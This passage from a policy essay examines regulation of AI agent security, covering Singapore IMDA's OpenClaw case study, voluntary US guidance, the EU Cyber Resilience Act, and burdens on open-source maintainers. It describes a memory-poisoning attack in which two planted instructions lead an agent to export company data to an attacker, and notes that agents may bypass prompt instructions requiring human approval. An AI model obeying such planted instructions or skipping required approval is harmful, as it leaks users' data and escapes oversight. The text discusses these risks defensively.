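Most official responses to agents have been advice. In May 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the most specific example. *Case Study* describes OpenClaw's configurations as "permissive by default" and argues that people should accept the risks deliberately, not by overlooking a setting.

IMDA advises users to keep OpenClaw off their main computer, give separate agents narrow jobs, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. It says the system should enforce that approval, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt. IMDA also recommends testing restrictions by asking the agent to do something forbidden, and warns that an ordinary container may not isolate the agent well enough.

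It also explains how an attack can build up in an agent's saved memory. An attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable, but together they make the agent send the company's data to the attacker the next time someone asks for a report.

A company with a security team could follow most of this advice, but someone who just wants an agent to forward a plumber's invoice probably could not, and is also less likely to read it. The advice leaves users to correct the default settings and places no duty on the people who choose them.

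American agencies have also relied on voluntary measures. In 2023 the cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in allied countries urged software makers to make products secure by default. This advice was addressed to the companies that could change the default settings, but they faced no fine for ignoring it. In January 2026 the standards institute NIST asked the public how developers should secure AI agents.

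Advice is quicker to write and revise than law. Singapore published its case study within six months of OpenClaw's first release, while the EU's requirement for safe defaults will start to apply three years after the Act came into force.

### Whether the law should decide

The main argument for legally requiring safe defaults is that software makers often delay them when left to themselves, as MongoDB did with its network default and Microsoft did with macros. Zoom acted much faster, but only after its weaknesses had become a scandal.

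A fine changes the calculation that favours shipping first. Releasing early pays only if L > sH + pF, where L is the value of the lead, H the expected harm, s the maker's share of that harm, p the chance of a fine and F its size. Suppose the lead is worth €1 million and the maker bears 5 percent of an expected €10 million in harm. Without a fine, releasing early costs the maker €500,000, which is less than the lead is worth. A 10 percent chance of a €15 million fine raises the expected cost to €2 million, so it pays to wait. A steward faces no fine, so its calculation stays the same. For a company, the result depends on whether authorities impose fines, which nobody can know before 2028.

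Critics worry about the burden on small projects. The Act addresses much of this concern by exempting unpaid volunteers and sparing stewards from fines. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports a warning from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, that 66 percent of open-source practitioners were unready for the deadline and unaware of it. Many of them will have no duties under the Act, which makes the figure less alarming.

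Maintainers may still get more work, because a manufacturer that traces an attack to an open-source component is likely to ask them for help, often urgently. OpenClaw's maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports they received. Manufacturers must share their fixes where applicable, which should help, but Fermigier notes that it is still unclear who will pay maintainers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* also raises the concern that the Commission's guidance does not clearly exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. Some of these organisations might withdraw their support to avoid becoming stewards.

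The other objection is that a law may fix the meaning of "secure" too early. Someone drafting rules for coding agents in early 2026 might well have required a person to approve every command. By August, Anthropic's experiment had found that its automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so such a law could have made the weaker protection compulsory.

The Act avoids this by letting companies choose their protections, but that leaves them unsure what will satisfy an authority. Detailed standards would reduce the uncertainty but could bring the problem back, since manufacturers would have less reason to go beyond them. The risk is much smaller for protections that have changed little in decades. A rule requiring a login before software accepts commands from the internet would have suited MongoDB in 2012 and would suit an agent's gateway now, whereas the best way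 to review an agent's commands changed within a single year.
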